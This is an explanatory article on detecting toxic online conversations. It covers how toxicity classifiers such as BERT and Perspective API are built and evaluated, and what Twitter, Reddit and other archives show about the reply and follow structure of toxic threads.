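# Detecting toxic conversations on social platforms from their structure and their text

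## How toxicity classifiers and conversation graphs work

Toxicity detection is the automatic identification of online posts and conversations that are hostile enough to drive people away. Social platforms, newspapers with comment sections and academic researchers rely on it because people write far more than moderators can read. One broad approach is to use a text classifier, which takes the words of a post and returns a score for how likely readers are to find it toxic. The other is to use a conversation graph, which records who answered whom, who follows whom and how the thread grew, but not the words. Studies of conversation shape still need a person or a classifier to identify which conversations were toxic.

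### Toxicity and its neighbours

Most research in this area takes its definition of toxicity from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and is likely to make someone leave a discussion. As worded, the definition requires both conditions. But *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) points out that the people who labelled Jigsaw's training comments could mark a comment as toxic if it met either one. A classifier trained on their labels therefore measures something a little wider than the definition. Under both versions, toxicity depends on how readers react, so the only standard for it is people's judgment.

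The United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* describes hate speech as communication that attacks or demeans a person or group because of their religion, ethnicity, nationality, gender or another part of their identity. International human rights law has no agreed definition, and the UN's working version leaves out remarks about states and public officials. This matters for political material, because a tweet that calls a minister a lying clown is toxic by Jigsaw's definition but is not hate speech by the UN's.

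*Lost in Moderation* (2025) follows the common practice of treating hate speech as one kind of toxicity. This works for slurs and threats, but less well for hate speech that relies on stereotypes or sarcasm and contains no rude words, which the paper also describes.

Communication scholars distinguish incivility, a rude or dismissive tone, from intolerance, which is content that attacks pluralism or whole groups. In *Beyond Hate*, Herrmann, Eder and colleagues (2026) had three annotators label 2,030 memes for both. Half the memes had neither, 31% had both, 13% were uncivil only and 6% were intolerant but civil. Incivility and intolerance usually occurred together, but a system that relied on tone alone would miss about one intolerant meme in six. The memes came from a benchmark of hateful images, so these proportions do not apply to ordinary tweets. The labels also have limited reliability.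 On Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the two expert annotators reached 0.77 for incivility and 0.78 for intolerance, but each agreed with the trained non-expert only at around 0.4.

A personal attack is a narrower category than toxicity because it must target a person. In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) asked crowd-workers whether a Wikipedia comment contained a personal attack or harassment, and whether it was aimed at the recipient, aimed at a third party, or quoted from someone else. "This policy is moronic" is rude, and some readers would call it toxic, but it isn't a personal attack because its target is a policy.

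*Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events* (2025) criticizes law, platforms and datasets for using overlapping but different notions of harmful speech. A classifier's score for detecting one kind of harmful speech is therefore weak evidence of how well it detects another.

### The Wikipedia comments

A classifier learns from examples that people have labelled. Jigsaw released the best-known English collection for the Toxic Comment Classification Challenge, a competition on the machine-learning site Kaggle. The comments come from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors argue about articles. Each comment is marked yes or no for six labels: toxic, severe toxic, obscene, threat, insult and identity hate. A "yes" means most annotators applied the label, according to the dataset's page at TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library. A comment can have a "yes" for several labels or for none.

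The training set has 159,571 comments, of which 16,225 (about 10%) have at least one label. Jigsaw supplied another 153,165 comments for testing but used only 63,978 for scoring.

Ten per cent is almost certainly more than Wikipedia's real share. Wulczyn and colleagues described how the share rose in their closely related collection of personal attacks. They first labelled 37,611 random comments and found attacks in just 0.9%. That was too few to train on, so they added 78,126 comments that users blocked for personal attacks had made around the time of their blocks. Attacks made up 16.9% of the added comments and 11.7% of the combined set. Enriching the data this way is sensible for training, but it can make classifier results reported on the enriched comments misleading.

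How researchers combine several people's judgements into one label also affects what a score means. If seven of ten crowd-workers call a comment an attack, a Kaggle-style label is 1, the majority verdict. Wulczyn and colleagues also tried using the fraction, 0.7. A model trained on majority verdicts estimates the chance that most people would see an attack, while one trained on fractions estimates the share of people who would. Training on fractions produced slightly better models, even for predicting the majority verdict.

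### How BERT scores a comment

BERT is a language model from Google researchers that turns text into vectors (lists of numbers) and, with some further training, can sort texts into classes. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) first trained it on a collection of books and the English Wikipedia, a total of 3.3 billion words. They picked 15% of the word pieces at random, masked most of those, and adjusted the model's weights until it could fill the gaps from the words on both sides. They also trained it to judge whether one sentence followed another. This stage needs no human labels because the answers come from the original text. The smaller of the two versions, BERT-base, has 110 million weights.

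A toxicity classifier built on BERT-base then handles a comment like this:

1. A tokenizer cuts the comment into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list of about 30,000. A word missing from the list comes apart into shorter pieces. The tokenizer also puts a special classification token, which stands for no word, in front of every text.
2. The model replaces each token with a vector of 768 numbers and passes the vectors through 12 layers. In every layer each token's vector takes in information from all the others, to its left and to its right. The word "sick" therefore ends up with one vector in "sick note" and another in "you make me sick".
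3. After the last layer, the vector of the classification token serves as a summary of the whole comment.
4. A small final layer weighs up the 768 numbers of this summary and produces one number, *z*, for each label. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−z), squeezes *z* into a score between 0 and 1. A *z* of 0 gives 0.50, a *z* of 2 gives 0.88 and a *z* of −3 gives 0.05.

Devlin and colleagues used a different function, softmax, in the last step. It makes the scores of all the labels add up to one, which suits tasks where only one label can apply. A comment in the Kaggle task can be obscene, threatening and insulting at once, so each label needs its own sigmoid.

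Before fine-tuning, the final layer is untrained, so its scores are meaningless. The summary vector is also of little use, because the first round of training did not prepare it for sorting comments. During fine-tuning, the researcher feeds in labelled comments, compares the scores with the labels and adjusts all the weights, old and new, to reduce the error. The error is usually measured with cross-entropy, which penalizes confident mistakes most heavily. If a comment is toxic and the classifier gives it a score of *p*, the penalty is −ln *p*, so a score of 0.9 gives a penalty of 0.11 and a score of 0.1 gives a penalty of 2.30.

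Fine-tuning doesn't take long. *Social Media Toxicity Classification Using Deep Learning* (2021) fine-tuned BERT-base on the Kaggle comments, and the training error reached its lowest point after about 48 minutes. The study also tried RoBERTa, which keeps BERT's design but changes the training procedure, and DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT with 66 million weights. It then applied its models to tweets about Brexit.

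Fine-tuning teaches the model whatever patterns the labels contain, including unwanted ones. According to the dataset's card on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, a comment with swear words is likely to be classified as toxic whatever its author meant, even if the author is joking about themselves. The fixed list of word pieces is another weakness, because a deliberately misspelt insult is split into pieces that the model has rarely encountered in insults. Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022) removed the list in *A New Generation of Perspective API*. Their model takes in raw bytes, the units in which computers store characters, and learns how to group them. A BERT model tailored to online comments performed slightly better than theirs in English but worse in most of the other languages they tested.

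### Perspective API

Many researchers use Perspective API, a free online service from Jigsaw, instead of training their own classifier. A program sends it text and gets back a score between 0 and 1 for toxicity, along with scores for narrower attributes such as insult, threat, profanity and identity attack. Jigsaw launched it in 2017 and, as Nieman Lab reported at the time, tested it with The New York Times, The Guardian, The Economist and Wikipedia. It now covers 18 languages, and Hartmann and colleagues put its peak traffic at 500 million requests a day. The early models were trained on Wikipedia comments, and the later byte-based model of Lees and colleagues was trained on 38 million labelled records, most of them in English. According to Jigsaw's documentation, as quoted by a GitHub user, a score of 0.8 means that eight in ten people would find the comment toxic. Hartmann and colleagues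 reject this interpretation. The service closes on 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

### One conversation, three graphs

Perspective and BERT classifiers normally score each post by itself. *The Structure of Toxic Conversations on Twitter* (Saveski, Roy and Roy, 2021) uses three graphs to describe the conversation around a post. An invented example shows how they differ.

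Ana posts a link to an article about fishing quotas (post 1). Ben replies that the quotas look fair (post 2), and Dee agrees with Ben (post 3). Cem tells Ana that only an idiot would trust that newspaper (post 4). Ana suggests that Cem read the article first (post 5), and Cem replies with another insult (post 6). Ana and Ben follow each other, and Dee follows Ben. Cem neither follows nor is followed by any of the others.

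| Graph | What it connects | Links in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Reply tree | Posts, each to the post it answers | 2→1, 3→2, 4→1, 5→4, 6→5 |
| Reply graph | Users, when one has replied to the other | Ben→Ana, Dee→Ben, Cem→Ana, Ana→Cem |
| Follow graph | Users, when one follows the other | Ana→Ben, Ben→Ana, Dee→Ben |

The root of the reply tree is the opening post. The tree here has a size of six posts, a depth of three (the number of steps from the root down to Cem's last insult) and a width of two (the largest number of posts at any one level). A researcher can rebuild the tree from Twitter data because every reply records which tweet it answers.

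In the reply graph, each node is a user rather than a post. Cem answered Ana twice, but his two replies make a single link. A quarrel of forty posts between two people would give a very deep tree but a reply graph with only two users, so it helps to have both the tree and the graph.

The follow graph shows relationships between users, most of which exist before the conversation starts. In the example, it contains three of the twelve possible links among four people, a density of 25%. It has two separate components, one with Ana, Ben and Dee and the other with only Cem. Both insults were between people in different components. For any two people who exchange replies, researchers can also count the accounts that both follow, including accounts outside the conversation. This count is called the pair's embeddedness, and it roughly measures how much their social circles overlap.

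Colouring the toxic posts, 4 and 6, shows where toxicity occurs in the conversation tree. Saveski and colleagues used Perspective to identify toxic posts in their study. Errors in the text scores therefore affect findings about structure, and it matters how researchers measure those errors.

### Measuring a classifier

A post counts as toxic if its score is above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more toxic posts but also flags more harmless ones. Saveski and colleagues chose 0.531 for Perspective because it balanced two measures of success on 600 tweets that people had labelled.

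Recall is the share of toxic posts that the classifier flags, and precision is the share of flagged posts that are toxic. The false positive rate is the share of harmless posts that the classifier flags. It is easy to confuse with the share of flagged posts that are harmless, which can be far larger. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (R), 2PR/(P + R), which is low if either of them is low.

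AUC, the area under the ROC curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen toxic post scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. If two toxic posts score 0.9 and 0.4 and three harmless ones score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the toxic post scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so AUC is 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gives 1.0 (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015, *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*).

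When toxic posts are rare, most of the posts a classifier flags can be harmless, even if it catches 80% of toxic posts and wrongly flags only 5% of harmless ones. If 3% of 10,000 posts are toxic, this classifier flags 240 of the 300 toxic posts and 485 of the 9,700 harmless ones, so only 33% of the flagged posts are toxic. Accuracy, the share of all posts classified correctly, hides this problem. The classifier's accuracy is almost 95%, while a program that never flagged anything would score 97%.

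The share of toxic posts in the material, the base rate, drives the result. Here is the same classifier on 10,000 posts at four base rates:

| Base rate | Toxic posts flagged | Harmless posts flagged | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,000 | 250 | 94% | 0.86 |
| 10% | 800 | 450 | 64% | 0.71 |
| 3% | 240 | 485 | 33% | 0.47 |
| 1% | 80 | 495 | 14% | 0.24 |

The classifier is identical in every row. A balanced test set, half toxic and half harmless, makes it look better than it would on a real platform, because the set has relatively few harmless posts to flag by mistake and plenty of toxic ones to catch. On a real platform, the vast majority of posts are harmless, so wrongly flagging even a small percentage of them produces many errors. A test set like the Kaggle comments, which is 10% toxic, also makes the classifier look better, but to a lesser degree.

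Brabec, Komárek and colleagues (2020), in *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance*, put this in a formula that follows from Bayes' theorem. With *b* for the base rate and FPR for the false positive rate,

precision = (recall × *b*) / (recall × *b* + FPR × (1 − *b*)).

Precision and F1 depend on *b*, but recall, the false positive rate and AUC do not. A classifier with an AUC of 0.98 on a benchmark can therefore still produce a large majority of false alarms in use. Brabec and colleagues add that much of the AUC can come from thresholds that nobody would choose because they produce too many false positives.

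The base rate can even change which of two classifiers scores higher. A more cautious classifier that catches only 60% of toxic posts but wrongly flags just 1% of harmless ones has an F1 of 0.75 on a balanced test set, below the 0.86 of the classifier above. At a base rate of 3%, the cautious classifier scores 0.62 and the other 0.47. A researcher who chose between them using balanced data would therefore pick the worse one for a platform with that base rate.

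*Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) recommends a test set that resembles the real distribution as closely as possible, with a correction for the base rate where such a set can't be obtained. Brabec and colleagues would make the correction the normal procedure, keeping every toxic post and calculating precision for the base rate of interest. Their approach is statistically better, because discarding toxic posts until their share looks realistic leaves too few to measure recall properly. With 300 toxic posts, a measured recall of 80% has a margin of error of about ±4.5 percentage points; with 5,000, it is about ±1 point.

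The formula corrects the counts, but it holds only if recall and the false positive rate are the same on the platform as in the test. That requires the posts to be similar, and Wikipedia editors disputing a footnote write differently from voters disputing an election. *HateDay* (2024) tested publicly available hate speech detectors on 240,000 annotated tweets, a random sample from a single day in September 2022, and found that they performed far worse than their results on standard academic datasets had suggested. Such a gap can come from the base rate, the unfamiliar text, or both.

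## Conversation archives and the shape of toxic threads

Most evidence on the shape of toxic conversations comes from archives. Researchers collect threads after they have ended, score every post with a classifier and look for features that the toxic threads share. Saveski and colleagues did this with 1.18 million Twitter conversations, which contained 58.5 million tweets by 4.4 million users. They recorded who followed whom as well as who replied to whom, so they could study individual users, pairs of users and whole threads.

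### Rebuilding the conversations

The conversations come from two collections. For the news collection, the researchers tracked the Twitter accounts of CNN, The New York Times, The Wall Street Journal, Fox News and Breitbart from May 2018 to May 2019. For the midterms collection, they tracked those of 1,430 candidates in the 2018 US midterm elections from a month before the vote until four months after it. They included a conversation if its opening tweet came from or mentioned one of these accounts, so some conversations began with ordinary users.

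At the time, Twitter's data linked each reply to the tweet it answered, but there was no way to request all the replies to a tweet. Saveski and colleagues got around this by using the mentions that Twitter adds to replies. Each reply automatically mentions everybody earlier in the chain, so a reply ten steps below a CNN tweet still mentions CNN. The researchers collected every tweet that came from or mentioned the chosen accounts, then linked each reply to the tweet it answered until they had whole reply trees.

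Follow graphs were harder to capture because people constantly follow and unfollow each other. Every day a program listed everyone who had posted in the previous 24 hours and downloaded whom they followed and who followed them, so a snapshot could be up to a day later than the tweet. If someone blocked an abuser before the snapshot, the data would show the two as strangers, which would slightly exaggerate how toxic strangers are.

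These conversations average about 50 tweets, but most exchanges on Twitter are much smaller. Salehabadi, Groggel and colleagues (2021), in *User Engagement and the Toxicity of Tweets*, randomly sampled English tweets from three days in April 2020 and found 85,389 that another user had answered directly within 48 hours. Of these, 81% had only one such reply. The findings of Saveski and colleagues apply to the larger public arguments around prominent accounts.

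### Toxicity spread over many accounts

More than half the users posted nothing toxic (59% in the news collection and 56% in the midterms collection). Saveski and colleagues grouped the others by their number of toxic tweets, on a logarithmic scale. The middle groups contributed most, at 15% to 18% of all toxic tweets each. The few extreme users contributed less, so removing them would leave most of the toxicity in place. The most active users had a smaller share of toxic tweets than people who rarely posted.

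Toxic users did not show much tendency to follow each other either. The assortativity coefficient measures how much similar users follow each other, from −1 (never) through 0 (as often as chance would predict) to 1 (always). In the news collection, it was 0.15 when the researchers grouped users by whether they had a toxic tweet, and 0.006 when they compared users by their number of toxic tweets.

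*Understanding Longitudinal Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit* (Kumar, Hancock and colleagues, 2022) found the same spread on Reddit. The researchers scored comments from January 2020 to June 2021 and identified 929,000 accounts with at least one comment above 0.9 on Perspective's severe toxicity score. These accounts were 3.1% of the total but wrote a third of all comments, the great majority of them harmless. The researchers then sorted about half of these accounts into three types by how toxic they were and how many of Reddit's communities they were toxic in.

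| Type of account | Share of accounts | Share of toxic comments | Median number of comments | Median toxic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occasional abuser | 71.7% | about 70% | 521 | 2.4% |
| Moderate abuser | 24.1% | 26% | 144 | 7.2% |
| Serial abuser | 4.3% | 3.1% | 25 | 18% |

The names are a little misleading. Serial abusers account for a smaller share of toxic comments than of accounts, so on average they post fewer toxic comments than occasional abusers do. Toxic comments make up a large share of what they post because they post so little overall.

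Classifier errors could make toxicity look more widespread than it is, because the classifier can wrongly flag anyone who posts. If its false positive rate is 5%, it has a 64% chance of flagging at least one tweet from a person who writes 20 harmless ones. Kumar and colleagues checked samples by hand and estimated that 72% of the comments they counted as toxic actually were. But stricter rules did not change either study's results much. Kumar and colleagues tried requiring up to five highly toxic comments before calling an account abusive, and Saveski and colleagues raised their threshold to 0.6 and 0.7.

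### Toxic replies and strangers

When analyzing pairs of users, Saveski and colleagues left out direct replies to the opening tweet because they wanted to know how participants treat one another. That left 9.2 million post-reply pairs in the news collection and 8 million in the midterms collection. In the news collection, a toxic post received a toxic reply with probability 0.30, compared with 0.18 for a non-toxic post. The corresponding figures for the midterms were 0.27 and 0.16.

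Shared topics would produce some of this pattern even without contagion, where one person's tone influences another's. Suppose that 30% of posts about abortion and 10% of posts about road repairs are toxic, that the two topics are equally common, and that people ignore the tone of the post they answer. A toxic post is then more likely to be about abortion, and so is the reply to it. The chance of a toxic reply is 25% after a toxic post and 19% after a non-toxic one.

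The relationship between the two people also mattered. After a toxic post in the news collection, the probability of a toxic reply was 0.30 if neither person followed the other, and between 0.22 and 0.24 if there was any follow link. After a non-toxic post, the direction of the link made a difference too:

| Relationship | News | Midterms |
|---|---|---|
| Neither follows the other | 0.18 | 0.17 |
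| Only the replier follows the poster | 0.158 | 0.156 |
| Each follows the other | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Only the poster follows the replier | 0.10 | 0.09 |

A person who follows a politician without being followed back is almost as likely to send a toxic reply as a complete stranger is. Consistent with this, a non-toxic post was more likely to draw a toxic reply when its author had many more followers than the replier.

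Embeddedness, the number of accounts that both people follow, was similarly linked to toxicity. In the news collection, the probability of a toxic reply to a toxic post was 0.315 for pairs with one account in common and 0.206 for pairs with 100. For non-toxic posts, it fell from 0.191 to 0.134. Saveski and colleagues suggest that people behave better when mutual acquaintances may be watching. Alternatively, people who follow many of the same accounts may agree more, and so have less to fight about.

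Toxic replies on Reddit also come mostly from strangers. Kumar and colleagues had no follow graph for Reddit, so they used earlier replies to tell whether two people had interacted before. Three quarters of the people who received toxic replies had never exchanged comments with any of their abusers. 95.6% of toxic encounters never recurred, but between 87% and 89% of all reply links on Reddit were also one-offs.

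About 114,000 people, or 7.2% of those who received toxic replies, got more than one from the same account. Another pattern, which the researchers call flooding, affected 3.3%. In one case, 74 different accounts posted toxic replies to a single comment by a vaccine sceptic.

Contested events can draw strangers into the same conversations. In the days after the murder of George Floyd in May 2020, the share of toxic comments on Reddit was about 30% higher than at the start of the month, although the number of active abusive accounts had barely changed. In the Minneapolis community, about a quarter of the accounts that posted toxic comments had never posted there before.

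### Replies across party lines

If disagreement explains why strangers are more toxic, replies between supporters of opposing parties should be more toxic than replies within a party. Singh, Mondal and Menczer (2026), in *F\*\*\* You Biden*, examined this in 2.4 million direct replies to 261,501 posts about the 2024 US election on X, as Twitter is now called. They had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, label posts and repliers as Democratic, Republican or unsure, and scored toxicity with Perspective. The median scores were higher across party lines in both directions:

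| Original post | Replies from the same party | Replies from the other party |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic | 0.156 | 0.237 |
| Republican | 0.164 | 0.263 |

These differences are modest. If we pick one reply from each party to a Democratic post at random, the Republican reply has the higher toxicity score about 58% of the time. For replies to Republican posts, the Democratic reply scores higher about 60% of the time. All four medians are also well below the thresholds researchers use to count a post as toxic, so the typical reply to an opponent was not toxic.

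The parties differed much more in how often they replied to each other. Republicans wrote 66% of the replies to Democratic posts, while Democrats wrote 29% of the replies to Republican posts. Singh and colleagues use this to explain why Democratic posts received slightly more toxic replies even though Republican posts were slightly more toxic themselves. Both toxicity differences are statistically significant but small. A random reply to a Democratic post has a higher toxicity score than a random reply to a Republican post about 52% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

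Some of the extra toxicity across party lines may come from the way users were labelled. The instructions to GPT-4o-mini listed attacks on Democrats and an angry tone towards them as signs of a Republican, and the reverse as signs of a Democrat. Hostility itself therefore made a reply to a Democratic post more likely to get a Republican label. Singh and colleagues reduced this problem by giving each user the label that most of their replies received, but this doesn't help with users who have only one reply in the data.

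There is also some evidence against the political explanation. Saveski and colleagues estimated users' politics from the news sites they linked to, and these estimates were almost useless for predicting toxic replies.

### Larger, wider and deeper trees

Saveski and colleagues defined a conversation's toxicity as the share of its tweets that were toxic. In both collections, conversations with larger, wider and deeper reply trees were more toxic on average.

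Defining toxicity as a share prevents longer conversations from counting as more toxic merely because they contain more tweets. Salehabadi and colleagues counted a conversation as toxic if it had at least one toxic tweet, and found that toxic conversations were longer. But if 3% of tweets were toxic at random, 6% of conversations with two tweets would contain a toxic one, as would 46% of conversations with 20 tweets. Their result would therefore appear even if length and toxicity were unrelated. They also found that toxic conversations had fewer distinct participants, which is harder to explain this way. In the archive of Saveski and colleagues, by contrast, toxicity rose with the number of users.

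The findings on size, width and depth overlap. Width has a correlation of 0.97 with size in both collections, so it is nearly the same measurement. This is expected when most people answer the opening tweet, because the widest level of the tree then contains most of the conversation. Depth is more independent, with correlations of 0.53 and 0.48, but it too may partly reflect size.

A similar pattern appears outside politics. *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026) traced chains of people who mentioned one another in discussions among programmers. The rate of toxicity rose with the length of a discussion's longest chain, although most toxic discussions had short chains because most discussions do.

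### The Wiener index

Two trees of the same size can have very different shapes. The Wiener index, which comes from chemistry, where it describes the structure of molecules, captures this in one number. It is the average distance between two posts in the tree, counted in reply links:

Wiener index = sum of the distances between all pairs of posts / number of pairs.

A thread of five posts has ten pairs of posts. If four people answer the opening post and nobody answers them, the tree is a star. Four pairs are then one step apart (the opening post and each reply) and six pairs are two steps apart (any two replies), so the index is (4 × 1 + 6 × 2)/10 = 1.6. If each post answers the one before it, the tree is a chain. Four pairs are then one step apart, three are two steps apart, two are three steps apart and one is four steps apart, so the index is (4 × 1 + 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 + 1 × 4)/10 = 2.0.

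The gap widens as the number of posts grows. For *n* posts, the index of a star is 2 − 2/*n*, which is always below 2, while the index of a chain is (*n* + 1)/3. A chain of 100 posts has an index of 33.7. The index is therefore low when people mostly reply to the author of the opening post and high when they reply to each other.

In the news collection, conversations with a higher index were more toxic overall. But when Saveski and colleagues divided the conversations into five groups by size, the index was unrelated to toxicity among small conversations, and a higher index went with less toxicity among large ones. In the midterms collection, the index had little relationship to toxicity overall, but toxicity fell as the index rose within every size group.

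The reason for the reversal is that large trees have more room for a high index and are also more toxic. Here is an invented example with 2,000 conversations:

| | Low index | High index |
|---|---|---|
| Small conversations | 800 conversations, 15% toxic posts | 200 conversations, 15% toxic posts |
| Large conversations | 200 conversations, 30% toxic posts | 800 conversations, 25% toxic posts |
| Average over all conversations | 18% | 23% |

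Average toxicity rises from 18% to 23% as the index rises, even though it doesn't rise within any group of conversations. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, and it happens because most conversations with a high index are large, and large conversations are more toxic on average.

With size controlled for, the index suggests that large conversations are more toxic when many people answer one post than when participants reply to each other at length. This is nearly the opposite of the popular picture of two people arguing back and forth until they lose their tempers. However, a tweet by Fox News attracts more direct replies than a tweet by an unknown user who mentions Fox News, and those replies may be angrier for reasons unrelated to the conversation's structure.

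### Sparse follow graphs

Toxic conversations had sparser follow graphs, with more separate components and higher modularity, a measure of how much the links run within groups rather than between them. This agrees with the results for pairs, since many participants in a sparse graph are strangers to each other.

Size complicates these findings too. The follow graph of Ana, Ben, Cem and Dee had a density of 25% and two components. If a stranger joins, the density drops to 15% (three links out of a possible 20) and the components increase to three, even if the stranger is polite. Saveski and colleagues report a regression that holds size fixed for the Wiener index, but not for these measures. Modularity is the weakest of the three because it was zero in 69% of the news conversations and 76% of the midterms ones. The evidence from pairs is better because the number of participants can create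 a difference between friends and strangers only less directly.

### Long threads and threads that get worse

The link between length and toxicity also appears outside Twitter. In *Persistent interaction patterns across social media platforms and over time*, Avalle, Di Marco and colleagues (2024) analysed about 500 million comments from eight platforms, the oldest from Usenet in 1989. They divided the comments into 25 datasets by platform and topic, grouped the threads in each dataset by length, and used Perspective to calculate the average share of toxic comments in each group. Longer threads were more toxic in nearly every dataset, and toxicity fell with length only in Usenet's politics group. When the researchers shuffled the toxicity labels among the comments, the rising trends almost always disappeared.

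One of the datasets has 464,764 Facebook comments about Brexit from the first seven months of 2016. Perspective gave 6% of them a score above 0.6, the same share as in the Facebook news dataset.

Longer threads are more toxic on average, but they don't generally become more toxic as they grow. Avalle and colleagues divided long threads into equal intervals and found that the share of toxic comments stayed about the same from beginning to end, so long threads tend to be more toxic from early on. Threads that lasted for more days or weeks were not generally more toxic. The toxic share did tend to rise during bursts, when people were posting fastest. These are averages, so some threads may still deteriorate and others may calm down.

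### Patterns that come from the classifier

A classifier that makes errors can still show which parts of a conversation are more toxic. If it misses toxic posts and flags harmless ones at constant rates throughout the conversation, the measured differences between parts shrink but do not change direction. Error rates that vary with position can distort the pattern.

Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, show how a classifier's errors could lead a researcher to conclude wrongly that conversations become more toxic with depth. Suppose 10% of comments are toxic at every depth of the reply tree. A classifier catches 80% of the toxic comments, but it also wrongly flags 5% of harmless comments at the root and one percentage point more at each level below. It will flag 12.5% of opening comments and 17.9% of comments six levels down, and the whole increase will come from false positives.

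Yue and Vance looked for such errors in 1.25 million comments on news articles that crowd workers had labelled. Claude Haiku 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, flagged 12% of the harmless comments without "you" or a related word, and 51% of those with four or more such words. People deep in a thread address each other more often, so Haiku's labels showed toxicity rising by 0.93 percentage points with each level. The human labels showed it falling by 0.12 points. The study also tested Detoxify, an open classifier trained on Jigsaw's data, as a substitute for Perspective. Detoxify's labels showed almost no change with depth, which suggests Perspective would not have produced Haiku's false pattern.

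Thread length had a small effect under the human labels, with the toxic share rising by 0.15 percentage points each time a thread doubled in length. If that rate holds throughout, the toxic share would be about 1.4 points higher in a thread of 1,024 comments than in a thread of two, in a collection where 7.6% of comments were toxic. Toxic replies were more strongly linked to toxicity in the comment above, which made a reply 2.39 times as likely to be toxic, compared with about 1.65 times in the Perspective scores of Saveski and colleagues. The two studies used different platforms, but the pattern also appears in human labels, so it is evidently not just a product of the classifier.

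Yue and Vance's result for depth is compatible with Saveski and colleagues' finding that deep trees contain more toxicity. Saveski and colleagues compared whole trees, while Yue and Vance compared comments at different depths, and a deep tree can have a high share of toxic posts with most of them near the top.

### Missing posts

An archive contains only what was still online when the researchers collected it, and platforms delete some of the worst posts. Deleting a post can also cut off the replies below it. In the fishing quota example, Cem's first insult (post 4) led to Ana's answer (post 5) and Cem's second insult (post 6). If a moderator removes post 4 before collection, posts 5 and 6 no longer connect to the opening post, and a program that rebuilds the tree from the root will miss them. The rebuilt conversation then has three posts instead of six, and none of the three is toxic.

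Deletion of this kind would probably weaken the measured link between size and toxicity, because it makes toxic trees smaller and less toxic. It also makes platforms hard to compare. Avalle and colleagues found toxic shares of 19% in the news and politics datasets from Voat, a lightly moderated site that has since closed, and 6% to 8% in most of those from Facebook and Twitter. Moderation on Facebook and Twitter may explain some of that difference.

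Etta, Cinelli and colleagues (2024), in *A Topology-Based Approach for Predicting Toxic Outcomes on Twitter and YouTube*, name the deletion of posts as a limitation even though they collected posts within a few days. Their YouTube trees are also weaker because they had to guess who was answering whom from the usernames in the text, as YouTube's data gave every reply under a comment the same parent.

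### An election and a football season

Etta and colleagues compared conversations about the Italian general election of September 2022 with those about the Italian football league in the same four months. The election conversations were more toxic on both Twitter and YouTube, despite football's reputation for abuse. On Twitter, 3.4% of election posts and comments scored 0.6 or higher on Perspective, against 2.0% for football. On YouTube the shares were 5.2% and 2.4%.

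On Twitter, election conversations also had larger and deeper reply trees. To test the differences between topics, the researchers shuffled the conversations' topic labels 1,000 times and counted how often the shuffled labels gave a gap as big as the real one. The width of the trees and the number of users did not differ significantly between topics. The Twitter test therefore does not support the paper's conclusion that election conversations were broader and involved more people.

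Average toxicity on Twitter did not change significantly after voting day for either topic. On YouTube it fell for both topics, including football, so the vote was probably not the cause.

The comparison is between topics, so it cannot show that larger election threads were more toxic than smaller ones. But it suggests why size and toxicity might go together elsewhere. A divisive subject attracts more people, keeps them arguing and makes them ruder. If the subject causes both the structure and the toxicity, a platform would not reduce toxicity by limiting the length of threads.

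Avalle and colleagues found some support for this idea. In four datasets, they could estimate users' political leanings from the news outlets those users liked, shared or commented on. Longer threads had a wider spread of leanings and more toxicity. But any two things that increase with thread length will rise together, so this doesn't establish that disagreement causes the toxicity. A stronger test would compare threads of the same length.

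Saveski and colleagues proposed experiments that make social connections more visible to the people in a conversation. For example, a platform could show a random half of its users which accounts they have in common with the person they are answering. If those users replied more politely than the others, the topic of the conversation could not explain the difference.

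## Predicting toxicity from the shape of a thread

In archived data, large conversations among strangers are more toxic on average, but an average is of limited use to a moderator watching one thread grow. Researchers have therefore tested in several studies whether structure can predict toxicity. They train a model on some conversations, give it partial information about others and count how often its predictions are right. Accurate predictions show that structure is associated with toxicity, but not that it causes it.

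### Forecasting the rest of a conversation

Saveski and colleagues tried to predict from a conversation's first ten replies how toxic the rest of it would be. The simplest predictor is the toxicity of those ten replies, because conversations that start badly tend to continue badly. To test whether structure improves the prediction, the researchers grouped conversations by their number of toxic tweets at the start, so that a conversation with four was compared only with others that had four. They then labelled each conversation by whether the share of toxic tweets in the rest of it was above or below its group's median, which means random guessing is right half the time.

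A conversation can be above the median even when few of its tweets are toxic. Suppose that conversations with no toxic tweets at the start have a median of 8% toxic tweets later on. A conversation that reaches 9% then counts as more toxic than expected.

The best models were gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the ones before it. Besides size and depth, their inputs included the number of tweets at each level of the reply tree, the density of the reply and follow graphs, the number of accounts that participants followed in common, participants' estimated politics, the order in which people joined and the time between replies.

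Without any text scores, the models' accuracy was 61.6% for news conversations and 59.9% for midterms conversations, with AUCs of 0.66 and 0.64. Measures of the reply graph were among the most useful inputs in both collections, and embeddedness was equally useful for news. Adding Perspective's scores for the opening tweets improved the predictions. With all the inputs, accuracy was between 61% and 64%, depending on the collection and how much of the conversation the model was given.

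Structure alone also did better than the Perspective scores alone. But this comparison favours structure, because matching conversations on their number of toxic tweets removes the most useful information in the scores. The text model could still use the difference between tweet scores of 0.55 and 0.95, but not the difference between a conversation with five toxic tweets and one with none.

The matching also doesn't control for topic. If divisive topics attract more strangers, a model could recognize such a topic from the sparse follow graph alone. Some of the 61.6% may come from recognizing topics this way.

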